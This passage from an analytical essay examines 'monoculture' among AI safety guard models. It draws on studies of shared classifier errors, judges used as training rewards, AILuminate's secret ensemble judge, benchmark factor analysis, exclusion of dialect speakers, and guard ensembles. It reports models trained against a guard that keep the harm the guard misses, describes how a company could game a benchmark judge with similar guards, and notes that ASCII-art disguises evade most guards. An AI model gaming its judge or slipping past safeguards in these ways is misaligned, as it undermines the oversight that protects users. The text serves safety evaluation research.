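The Qwen Team trained a small chat model this way but chose other judges to avoid grading it with its own reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these results for the version that answers without reasoning first:

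| Training | Safe answers (Qwen judge) | Safe answers (WildGuard) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Reward from Qwen3Guard only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety, helpfulness and not refusing | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With the guard as the only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. Both judges rated it almost perfectly safe, so only the refusal rate revealed the problem. With the mixed reward, the judges' safety scores differed by almost 12 percentage points. Based on WildGuard's score alone, the model would seem to need little more safety work, but the other judge still rated more than one answer in eight unsafe. The stricter judge was a large general model from the same Qwen family as the guard, so a shared family does not always make a judge lenient.

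*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of what happens to a judge's misses during training. Jev is a commercial classifier that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. A developer can save money by accepting Jev's high-confidence verdicts and sending only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge, but then nothing rechecks the answers that Jev gets wrong with high confidence.

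Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. Most guard tests lack this item-by-item comparison. It shows a large overlap in errors, but it can't separate the effect of shared training data from that of answers that are hard to judge. A company that used Jev as its guard and Llama Guard 3 as its judge would be in roughly the situation shown in the second row of the table of judges above.

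Lee and colleagues then trained two chat models with Jev's probability as the reward and used Qwen3Guard to track the harm that Jev missed. The missed harm fell in all 11 runs, but in most of them it fell more slowly than the harm Jev caught, so it made up a growing share of what remained. This result is milder than the invented example, where the missed answers did not decrease at all.

When Lee and colleagues used a yes-or-no verdict as the reward instead of a probability, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs. A likely reason is that a probability reward still rises when the model makes a doubtful answer safer, whereas a yes-or-no reward is already at its maximum for an answer just under the threshold.

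Replacing the judge afterwards didn't help much. People found ten harmful answers among those that Jev had confidently passed late in training. Each language-model judge that Lee and colleagues tried, including the most advanced, caught at most one of them. Ten answers are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that a second judge may add little after a model has trained against the first, even if the two judges looked usefully different beforehand.

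Training with a classifier can still be useful. When the training also rewarded helpfulness, the success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests against one of the chat models fell from 28.7% to 3.3% or less, as scored by HarmBench's own classifier.

Jev also has version numbers, which Perspective lacked. This made it easy to check an update. When a new version came out, Lee and colleagues ran all 4,324 of their test items through it for 14 cents and found that it agreed with the old version on at least 98% of items in every dataset. The new version still had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one.

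### AILuminate's secret judge

MLCommons tries to prevent anyone from using the judge for its AILuminate benchmark as a guard model. The judge is an ensemble, a group of models whose verdicts a program combines into one. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a single ready-made judge might favour systems from its own developer. Some of the models are open guard models that MLCommons trained further for the benchmark, and others are general language models with detailed instructions. MLCommons does not reveal which models it chose, what data it trained them on, or how it combines their verdicts.

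The main reason for keeping the judge secret is that a company that had it could run it as a guard, replace every answer it flagged with a refusal, and get a violation rate of 0%, as in the worked example. Even if the judge missed a good deal of harm, the company's system would earn the top grade, "Excellent", which requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%.

This protection also prevents outsiders from checking which hazards or writing styles the judge handles badly, and from repeating a grading on their own computers. Hartmann and colleagues present MLCommons as a model of independence, accountability and stable funding, but they also require that outsiders be able to audit a measuring tool's weights and training data, which a secret judge does not allow.

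Ghosh and colleagues report that the judge's errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and that the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result, so the measured violation rate is probably too high for most systems. A product whose guard resembles the judge could be an exception.

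Such a resemblance is quite possible. Ghosh and colleagues name Llama Guard, WildGuard, Aegis and ShieldGemma among the guards they considered, all open models that companies also use in products. The general models they considered include members of the Llama and Mistral families, from which several of those guards were derived. If a company protects its chatbot with Llama Guard, the jury may therefore include a related model, and neither the company nor its customers can find out.

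Two features of the ensemble should reduce the overlap. MLCommons retrained members on answers that three people had labelled, and similar training corrected many of Llama Guard's misses when NVIDIA turned it into Aegis. Combining several models also helps, but less if they miss the same violations, and MLCommons has not said how often they do.

AILuminate grades most systems relative to a reference system, which cancels out some of the judge's errors but not those it shares with a system's guard. If the judge misses a fifth of every system's violations, the ratios between systems stay the same. But suppose the reference system and a company's chatbot both give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the company adds a guard that misses exactly the violations the judge misses. The measured rate is then 4% for the reference system and 0% for the chatbot, although 1% of the chatbot's answers are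 still harmful.

Secrecy stops a company from copying the judge exactly, but the company could still run all four of the named guards together, which might block much of what the judge can recognise. It could do this without intending to cheat, because the guards are popular.

### Eight benchmarks and three patterns

Looking at several benchmarks gives buyers less protection against the weaknesses of one judge if the benchmarks measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

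Like Jo and colleagues, they used item response theory, in this case to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results, looking for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between the eight sets of abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

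| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks largely measure the same thing. OR-Bench-Hard measures whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, and models that were strict on the other tests in its group tended to do badly on it. Averaging all eight scores would hide that trade-off and count strictness several times. However, a single factor explains less than half the variation, which suggests that safety benchmarks don't all measure the same thing.

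The last column of the table shows that the three groups match the three ways of scoring answers. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench does, yet it is grouped with a health benchmark that also scores answers by matching phrases. Shared scoring methods may therefore have created some of the pattern that looks like a shared ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the judge that each benchmark prescribes, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Rescoring all the answers with a common set of judges would help to do so. They also warn that their names for the factors are only summaries, and that the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

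The analysis also can't detect the failures that matter most to the monoculture argument. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model got the same result. If all 192 models gave a harmful answer to a prompt, or the study's judge wrongly passed all their answers, that prompt would have no effect on the three factors.

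## When shared failures do more harm than scattered ones

Premise 4 of the monoculture argument is that coinciding failures do more harm than scattered ones. Whether this is true depends on how many safeguards have to fail before anyone gets hurt. Some harms occur only when every safeguard fails, while others can occur when just one does.

### Five classifiers, three outcomes

Suppose five classifiers are each wrong on about 10% of inputs. If one company runs all five in a row, a harmful answer reaches a user only when all five miss it. If five rival services run one each, someone who wants a dangerous recipe needs only one service to miss the request, while someone with a harmless question goes without an answer only when all five wrongly block it.

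| What has to go wrong | Independent errors | Separately built, some inputs hard | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five layers of one product miss a harmful answer | 0.001% | 3.7% | 10% |
| At least one of five services misses a harmful request | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| All five services block a harmless request | 0.001% | 3.7% | 10% |

If five guards err independently, each on 10% of inputs, the chance that all five are wrong on the same input is 0.1⁵, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵. The middle column uses the hypothetical guards from the discussion of correlated failure, each of which is wrong on 82% of the hard inputs (a tenth of the total) and 2% of the rest.

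Diversity among safeguards makes it much less likely that every layer fails or that every service refuses a harmless request. But it also makes it more likely that a harmful request succeeds on at least one service. Both effects are smaller when some inputs are hard for all of them to classify.

The case for variety is strongest inside a single product. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent might filter the prompt, train the main model to refuse, and filter the answer. If the layers have different weaknesses, few requests get past them all. Competitors' choices hardly matter here, but if the market offers only a few closely related safety classifiers, the company has few options for adding a different layer.

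Adding varied layers also blocks more harmless messages, because each message must get past every layer. If each layer wrongly blocks 10% of harmless messages, five independent layers together block 41%, while five copies of one classifier block only 10%. A company that adds varied layers therefore has to make each one more lenient or accept many more wrongful blocks.

Premise 4 is false for harms that need only one leak, where a good shared guard would be safer than several different ones. A working piece of malware does the same damage whichever service wrote it, and an attacker can try each service in turn. Suppose an attacker tries ten phrasings on each of five services, and each phrasing has an independent 10% chance of getting past any given guard. The attacker succeeds 65% of the time if the services share a guard, and 99.5% of the time if they have different guards with independent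 errors.

Shared failures can do more harm than scattered ones when an attacker needs continuing access. A gang that uses chatbots to write thousands of scam messages may lose its account when the company notices. If the next service uses the same safety classifier, the gang can reuse the phrasing that worked before, but if the classifier is different, it may have to find new phrasing.

Refusal by every service is the reverse of the one-leak case. If one chatbot refuses to answer a nurse's question about fatal doses, the nurse can try another, which is little more than a nuisance. If every chatbot refuses, the nurse gets no answer. Variety helps only people who try a second service, and many presumably don't.

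Real classifiers also differ in quality. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general language models and guard models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmless. One version of Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 flagged 10% and missed 54%. If two services used these models as filters, at least 54% of the harmful items would get past one of them, but at most 10% of the harmless items would be blocked by both. So the most lenient filter in a market largely determines how easily an attacker succeeds and how many people have harmless requests blocked by every service.

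### Harms that grow faster than the number of failures

Many harms simply add up. If five chatbots each give one user poor diet advice, it makes little difference whether the users asked the same question.

Other harms grow faster than the number of services that fail, usually because the people who deal with them have limited capacity. Banks' fraud teams may cope if one chatbot starts writing convincing scam messages, but if every chatbot does so in the same week, the extra victims may wait longer for help and lose more. A company can also take a faulty product offline without much disruption if its users can switch to a rival whose safeguard still works.

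Suppose harm is the square of the number of services that fail on an input, so three simultaneous failures do nine times as much harm as one. Five services average 0.5 failures per input, however their errors are correlated. But the average harm is 0.70 with independent errors, 1.85 with separately built guards, and 2.5 with one shared guard.

There is a general rule behind these figures. Let h(K) be the harm when K out of n services fail, with no harm when none do, and let each service fail with probability p. If the harm curve bends upwards, then

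h(K) ≤ (K/n) · h(n)

because the curve lies below the straight line that joins its ends. The average of K is np, so the average harm is at most p·h(n). That is exactly the harm a shared guard causes, since it fails everywhere with probability p and nowhere otherwise. Sharing is therefore the worst arrangement for any harm whose curve bends upwards. If the curve bends downwards, because the first leak does most of the damage, the inequality reverses and sharing is the best arrangement.

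Premise 4 is a claim about the shape of this curve. Tests of guard models count errors but don't measure the resulting damage, so for now the claim needs a separate argument for each kind of harm.

### How a better ranking can leave firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan found a different source of harm in hiring, where firms compete for the same people. In their basic model, two firms each hire one person from a shared pool of candidates, whose true values the firms can't see. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

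A small example shows the problem. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. A firm's own staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of the person a firm hires is as follows:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival buys the ranking |
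|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm buys the ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever its rival does. But if both buy it, each gets 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each would get if neither did.

The proof that this can happen has four steps:

1. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the staff, the firm that hires second would do better with its own list. A shared list leaves it with that list's second choice, whereas a fresh list may pick out someone the first one undervalued.
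2. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm therefore keeps its own staff until the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost independence. At some level of accuracy, the two options are equally good.
3. At that level, two firms that both use the algorithm do as well as a firm that relies on its staff against a rival with the algorithm. That is worse than two firms that both rely on their staff, because a more accurate rival is more likely to take the best candidate first.
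4. If the algorithm improves slightly beyond that level, buying it is strictly better for each firm, but both would still be better off if neither did.

Steps 1 and 3 rest on assumptions that always hold in the Mallows model but not in every model of noisy rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, a common alternative, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

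The losses they calculate are small. One example has a loss of about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved a limit for any number of firms: if candidates' values are never negative and rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, the firms' free choices give at least half of the best achievable total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the original model.)

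Their proof compares the people the firms hire with those they would hire under the best combination of rankings. Firms that chose earlier will already have hired some of the second group. If these candidates make up at least half the value of the best outcome, the firms together have secured at least half. Otherwise, more than half of that value was still available when each firm's turn came. Firms could have got it by changing their ranking method, so if none of them wants to change, they must already be getting at least that much.

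### Deployers don't compete for messages

The hiring result depends on scarcity, because once one firm hires a candidate, its rival has to choose someone else. Guards don't compete in this way, since two chatbots can both block the same harmful request.

Without scarcity, the first and third steps of the proof no longer apply. If harms add up, each deployer that switches to a more accurate guard reduces the total harm, even if all deployers choose the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is therefore no reason to expect a better shared guard to increase the number of misses.

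The conflict between individual and collective interests can return if the harm curve bends upwards. Suppose five services use separately built guards that each wrongly block 10% of harmless requests, and a new guard blocks only 8%. Each service improves its own figures by switching, but once all five have switched, the share of harmless requests that all five refuse rises from 3.7% to 8%. Each deployer would see only the improvement in its own data.

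### Exclusion when there is no fixed number of places

Hedden and Raghavan answer three kinds of objection to monoculture, about exclusion, agency and information. On exclusion, they argue that a shared algorithm can't leave more people jobless if the number of jobs is fixed, building on *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023).

In Peng and Garg's model, every firm makes offers to candidates who score above a cutoff, and the cutoffs adjust until all jobs are full. If firms use different algorithms, each candidate has several chances of a high score, so cutoffs must rise to keep firms from hiring more people than they have jobs for. Different algorithms usually lead to better hires. As the number of firms grows, nearly all the jobs go to the strongest candidates, provided scoring errors are rarely extreme.

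Hedden and Raghavan grant that if every firm hires anyone above a fixed threshold, more people get jobs when the firms use different algorithms. They set this case aside because it assumes that variety creates jobs, which they see no reason to expect.

Guard models fit the case the paper set aside, because a guard's threshold doesn't move when another company allows a message, and chatbots have no fixed number of harmless questions to answer. If five independent guards each allowed 90% of harmless requests, 99.999% of those requests would get past at least one guard, compared with 90% if all five services shared a guard.

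Two of their supporting arguments fail for the same reason. They point out that when employers use different algorithms, a candidate ranked second by every algorithm can still end up jobless, because other people may take all the jobs. With thresholds, a request fails everywhere only if every guard blocks it. They also doubt that getting past an automatic screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. For a chatbot user, getting past the guard is usually most of what matters, although the main model may still refuse.

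In their conclusion, Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture probably excludes more people when opportunities aren't exclusive, as with film awards, where every show can choose the same actor. They expect competition to limit the problem because viewers would lose interest in a show that only repeated the last one's results. A chatbot company could also attract customers by answering harmless questions that its rivals refuse. It has a strong incentive to do so if millions of people want the answers, as with recipes involving knives, but a weak one if the refused users belong to a small language community.

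Part of their reply is still correct. If thresholds stay fixed, varied guards give harmful requests, as well as harmless ones, more chances to get through. Suppose regulators wanted harmful requests to succeed somewhere no more often with five independent guards than with one shared guard. Each guard could then miss only 2.1% of them instead of 10%. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, tightening the thresholds that far would raise wrongful blocks from 10% to about 30% of harmless requests at every service.

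Even then, all five services would refuse only 0.24% of harmless requests. Most people whom a shared guard would shut out everywhere would gain access, but everyone else would be refused three times as often. Stricter cutoffs offset part of the benefit of variety, as in Peng and Garg's labour market.

### Gaming the guard and learning from mistakes

The objections from agency hold that monoculture might give people too little control over decisions they dislike, because a rejected applicant has no different process to prepare for. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm responds to things people can change, such as their qualifications. Chatbot users also have some control over a guard, since they can often rephrase a question. But if the guard reacts to a user's dialect, that user would have to write in a different dialect to avoid triggering it.

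Monoculture might also give people too much control, since everyone has the same target and a trick that works once works everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that variety can encourage gaming too, because an applicant may do best by picking one firm and learning to beat its algorithm. This reply applies at least as strongly to AI safeguards, because an attacker who needs only one answer can choose the weakest service. The main advantage of variety is that beating one safeguard doesn't automatically beat the rest.

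Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. The simpler objection is that many imperfect judges collectively know more than a single judge. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did better still, so a monoculture can match variety if it combines many sources.

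Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. To study it, they model people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one that looks better so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people may abandon it and never discover their mistake. When everyone sees the same record, one such run misleads them all. When separate groups keep separate records, some groups will probably continue with the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, combining the records of separate groups identifies the better option more often than using a single record that everyone shared from the start.

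A shared guard can get stuck in the same way. If every service blocks questions about a certain drug, nobody collects evidence on whether answering them would be harmless. With several guards, one service may answer the questions for a year without trouble and so provide that evidence.

However, the theorem concerns what an observer with everyone's records could conclude. Competing companies don't usually pool their users' conversations, so there may be evidence that no guard developer sees. Deployers can also explore deliberately, as Google does when it shows some lower-ranked search results to see how people respond. A company could safely do this with borderline jokes, but hardly with requests for weapons.

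### Speech that every service blocks

Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman make the best-known argument about exclusion. They hold that a single employer that uses an arbitrary test, such as whether applicants enjoy puns, doesn't wrong the people it rejects. Employers have no general duty to choose their tests well, although rejecting someone because of race is wrong for other reasons. But if most employers use the same arbitrary test, the people who fail it lose access to a whole area of life. A loss that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary test can't provide.

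Unlike a simple complaint about bias, this argument applies even if the excluded people have nothing else in common. It is stronger when more services exclude a person and when the lost opportunity is more important, so a guard that blocks somebody's jokes everywhere matters much less than one that blocks their questions about housing law.

People whose ordinary speech resembles abuse are the clearest candidates for this kind of exclusion. Perspective and several academic classifiers had this problem with African-American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews a similar finding from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors. HateCheck includes harmless sentences in which people use a slur about their own group with affection or pride. Two commercial services and two academic models labelled only about 18% to 40% of these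 correctly. All four handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly, so the difficulty was specific to reclaimed slurs.

Newer guards also appear to lean in the same direction. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three of them, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge (built on Mistral), on English sentences from the web. The three had different base models and hazard categories.

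| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 flags | MD-Judge flags | Qwen3Guard flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |

All three guards flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often, so replacing one with another wouldn't remove the pattern. Using different guards across services would still help some people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of the sentences about transgender people, and if every service used it, those sentences would be flagged everywhere. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 38.1%, so no more than 38.1% can have been flagged by all three, and at least 44% of the sentences that Qwen3Guard flagged must have passed Llama Guard 3.

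These rates overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the sentences had already triggered at least one of four older filters for toxic or sexual text. Some flags were surely right, though two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. But the sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, and the students were judging whether to remove text from training data, not whether a chatbot should discuss it.

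Differences in what people write about each group can also look like a model's bias against a group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a language model that wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, most of the gap in wrongful flags disappeared, but gaps in missed hate speech remained.

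That finding suggests that the guards' errors have less to do with mentions of a group than with the way some of its members talk. The complaint would then apply to fewer people, but those people would still be refused everywhere.

The same people may also get less protection. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two multilingual guard models, in 11 languages. (Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a Swedish company.) In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful sentences from harmless lookalikes. One system wrongly flagged the most harmless text and missed the most harm in the same language. Raising such a system's threshold for flagging text would let through more of the community's ordinary speech, but also more of the abuse aimed at the community.

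Shared training data can produce this kind of exclusion even if every developer does careful work. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a small group of people whom a classifier should accept. If the training data has no examples from the group, nothing in it distinguishes the group's members from people the classifier should reject, and every model trained on that data may reject them. If the group makes up a share s of the population, a random sample of n examples includes none of its members with probability (1 − s)ⁿ.

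Suppose the group writes one message in 10,000. A random training set of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none of the group's messages. If five developers each collect their own set of that size, the chance that all five sets contain none is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. A single shared set of 50,000 messages has the same chance of containing none, but if it does contain any, all five developers have at least one example. With separate sets, more than a third of developers would typically have none. By this calculation, pooling data is better than splitting it. Sharing becomes dangerous when the shared set is no larger than the one each developer would have collected alone, or when it draws on a source the group doesn't use.

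### A measure of concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 if everyone buys the same product and 0.25 if four products have equal shares. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, uses it to study farms that get fertiliser advice from different models.

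If one farm uses too much fertiliser, the damage is mostly local. If thousands make the same mistake, the damage may grow faster than the number of farms, so Belgaid adds a penalty on the square of their combined error. When all the models are equally accurate and err independently of one another, the average loss per farm is

L = (r/2) · [1 + λ(c·HHI + (1 − c)/n)]

where r is a model's average squared error, λ is the weight given to the system-wide damage, c is the part of a model's error that affects all its users alike, and n is the number of farms. With many farms the last term almost vanishes, and the extra loss depends on concentration.

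The HHI treats different models as unrelated. Belgaid therefore gives a second version that replaces the concentration term with a sum over every pair of models. The sum weights each pair's market shares by the covariance of the two models' errors, so models that make the same mistakes count as nearly the same model.

A similar measure works for guards. If guard i has a share qᵢ of deployers, and every guard misses a share p of harmful inputs, the chance that two randomly chosen deployers both miss the same input is

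p² + p(1 − p) · Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢqⱼρᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the misses of guards i and j, and equals 1 when i and j are the same guard. The double sum is the weighted concentration, which equals the HHI if different guards' misses are uncorrelated. The table below uses a miss rate of 10% and the correlation of 0.64 from the invented example.

| Market shares | HHI | Weighted concentration | Chance that two deployers both miss |
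|---|---|---|---|
| One guard with 100% | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Four guards with 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 0.77 | 7.9% |
| Four guards with 25% each | 0.25 | 0.73 | 7.6% |

The market with four equal guards has an HHI three-quarters lower than the monoculture's, but the chance that two deployers miss the same input is only about a quarter lower.

Belgaid's results are just as sensitive to correlation. Spreading farms across the three best models reduced the modelled loss by 11% to 42% for five kinds of cereal farming in Morocco, with the average error allowed to rise by no more than 10%. The reduction fell to between 1% and 16% when the models' common errors had a correlation of 0.5, and practically disappeared at 0.95 or more. The correlations and the weight on system-wide damage were assumptions, so these figures describe how the model behaves and don't estimate what farmers would gain.

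His model also gives a threshold for when a less accurate alternative is worth using. With many users and independent models, moving some of them from the best model to the second best reduces the total loss if

λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2c·r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two models' average squared errors. If the second model's error is 20% larger and c is 0.25, λ must exceed 0.4. If the two models' common errors have a correlation of 0.64, it must exceed about 1.3. Supporters of variety therefore need to show that system-wide damage is serious, and more so the more alike the available guards are.

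The objection by Jo and colleagues that correlations depend on the chosen baseline also applies to any such measure for guards. Measuring the chance that two deployers both miss an input avoids part of this problem, because testers can count joint misses without deciding what independence would look like, though they still have to choose which inputs to test. Hu has published every model's verdict on every test item, including the verdicts of four guard models. This would be enough for a first estimate of the joint errors, but the market shares are still unknown.

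If each classifier's miss rate stays the same, less overlap between their misses gives more chances to an attacker who needs an answer from only one system, so a lower chance of joint misses isn't always better.

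## Ways to keep shared standards without shared failures

Premise 5 of the monoculture argument is that more diversity is attainable and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Developers can share hazard categories and still differ in the guards they run, the rules they add and the labels they train on.

### Several guards in one product

A company that runs three guards on each message can block it if any guard flags it, or only if at least two do. The table below assumes that each guard misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones. These rates are close to the 9.6% and 9.1% that *TRACE* reports for PolyGuard 8B on prompts. The last two columns use the invented guards from earlier, which are each wrong on 82% of the hardest tenth of inputs and 2% of the rest.

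| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Wrongful blocks, independent errors | Misses, some inputs hard | Wrongful blocks, some inputs hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Block if any of three flags | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Block if at least two flag | 2.8% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Majority voting sharply reduces both kinds of error if the guards' errors are independent, but it does almost nothing if some messages are hard for every guard, because each guard gets most of those messages wrong and so the majority usually does too.

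Blocking a message when any guard flags it still prevents nearly half of the misses, but a single guard with a lower threshold could do almost as well. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, a single guard that wrongly blocks 15.2% of harmless messages would miss 6.2% of harmful ones, only 0.7 percentage points more than the three guards together. The two extra guards would help more if errors were independent. The three together would then miss 0.1% of harmful messages while wrongly blocking 27.1% of harmless ones, whereas a single guard that wrongly blocked as many would miss 2.5%.

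The benefit of voting also varies in experiments on other tasks. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of council meetings, all built on the same underlying model. Their accuracy ranged from 84.7% to 86.7%, and a majority vote reached 87.7%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to give the same wrong answer.

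Voting should work better against erratic errors. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines four judges whose verdicts sometimes flipped after changes that should have made no difference. For any two judges, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the items where at least one did.

Companies also need to test all their safeguards together. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their seven safeguards would together refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the combined system refused 83%.

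### What a second guard costs

Adding another guard takes little compute. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general language models instructed to act as guards. Three systems led on ordinary harmful prompts, with no statistically significant difference in how many they caught.

| System | Developer | Harmful prompts caught | Wrongful blocks | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
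|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Alibaba | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| ministral-3b | Mistral | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |

These results support premise 5, because a deployer can choose among three companies' models without accepting a much weaker guard. Batching prompts reduces the cost of Qwen3Guard to less than half a cent per thousand prompts. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) likewise describes a small classifier that performs about as well as a far larger guard that reasons before answering, though it notes that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

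The test by Waibl and colleagues leaves out borderline messages, so these systems would probably do worse in ordinary use. The published rates also don't show what share of messages two systems both missed. For Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, that share could be between 0% and 5.1%.

Some attacks defeat nearly every available guard. When Waibl and colleagues disguised harmful requests as pictures made of keyboard characters, 17 of 19 guards caught fewer than half of them. The other two also flagged most harmless requests in the same format, so adding either one would mainly have blocked the format.

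A company could instead use a second model to predict when its guard is wrong and send those messages for review. *CorrectGuard* (2026) reports that such models can find errors on unfamiliar kinds of data but help less when the guard is already accurate.

### Rules supplied at the time of use

Some companies need rules that no general hazard list would contain. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. The paper's guard lets a deployer write a rule in ordinary language, such as "do not give discounts". The guard receives this rule along with the conversation and reports whether the chatbot broke it.

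To train DynaGuard, the researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. DynaGuard then learned to apply a whole policy at once.

The test has 543 conversations and uses rules that were not in the training data.

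| Model | F1 on new rules |
|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 |

The comparison puts the older guards at a disadvantage, because many of the rules are unrelated to safety and the researchers had to fit all of them into one extra category for Llama Guard 3. Still, Qwen3, a general model with no special training as a guard, followed new rules far better than the three older guards did.

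Majumdar and colleagues found something similar: giving Llama Guard 4 Bluesky's rules did little to correct its misses. On a random sample of posts, a general-purpose Mistral model caught 88% of the harmful ones while flagging about 10% of all posts. Shieldstral, Mistral's policy-adaptive guard model, caught 96% but flagged more than three times as many posts. A deployer with unusual rules should therefore test general-purpose models as well as guard models.

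Training for flexibility may slightly reduce accuracy on familiar hazards. A smaller version of DynaGuard trained only on safety data scored 79.6 on WildGuard's safety test and 33.3 on the new rules. A version trained on twice as many examples, half of them about following policies, scored 74.5 on the safety test and 71.8 on the new rules.

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a guard follows a change of policy. The guard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, checks content against each rule in turn and identifies the rule it breaks. Its developers trained it on examples whose correct label depends on the rules. For instance, adding an exemption can change a message's label from unsafe to safe. The test has 500 items of each type below.

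| Default label | Label under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL 8B correct | SingGuard correct, fast mode | SingGuard correct, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |

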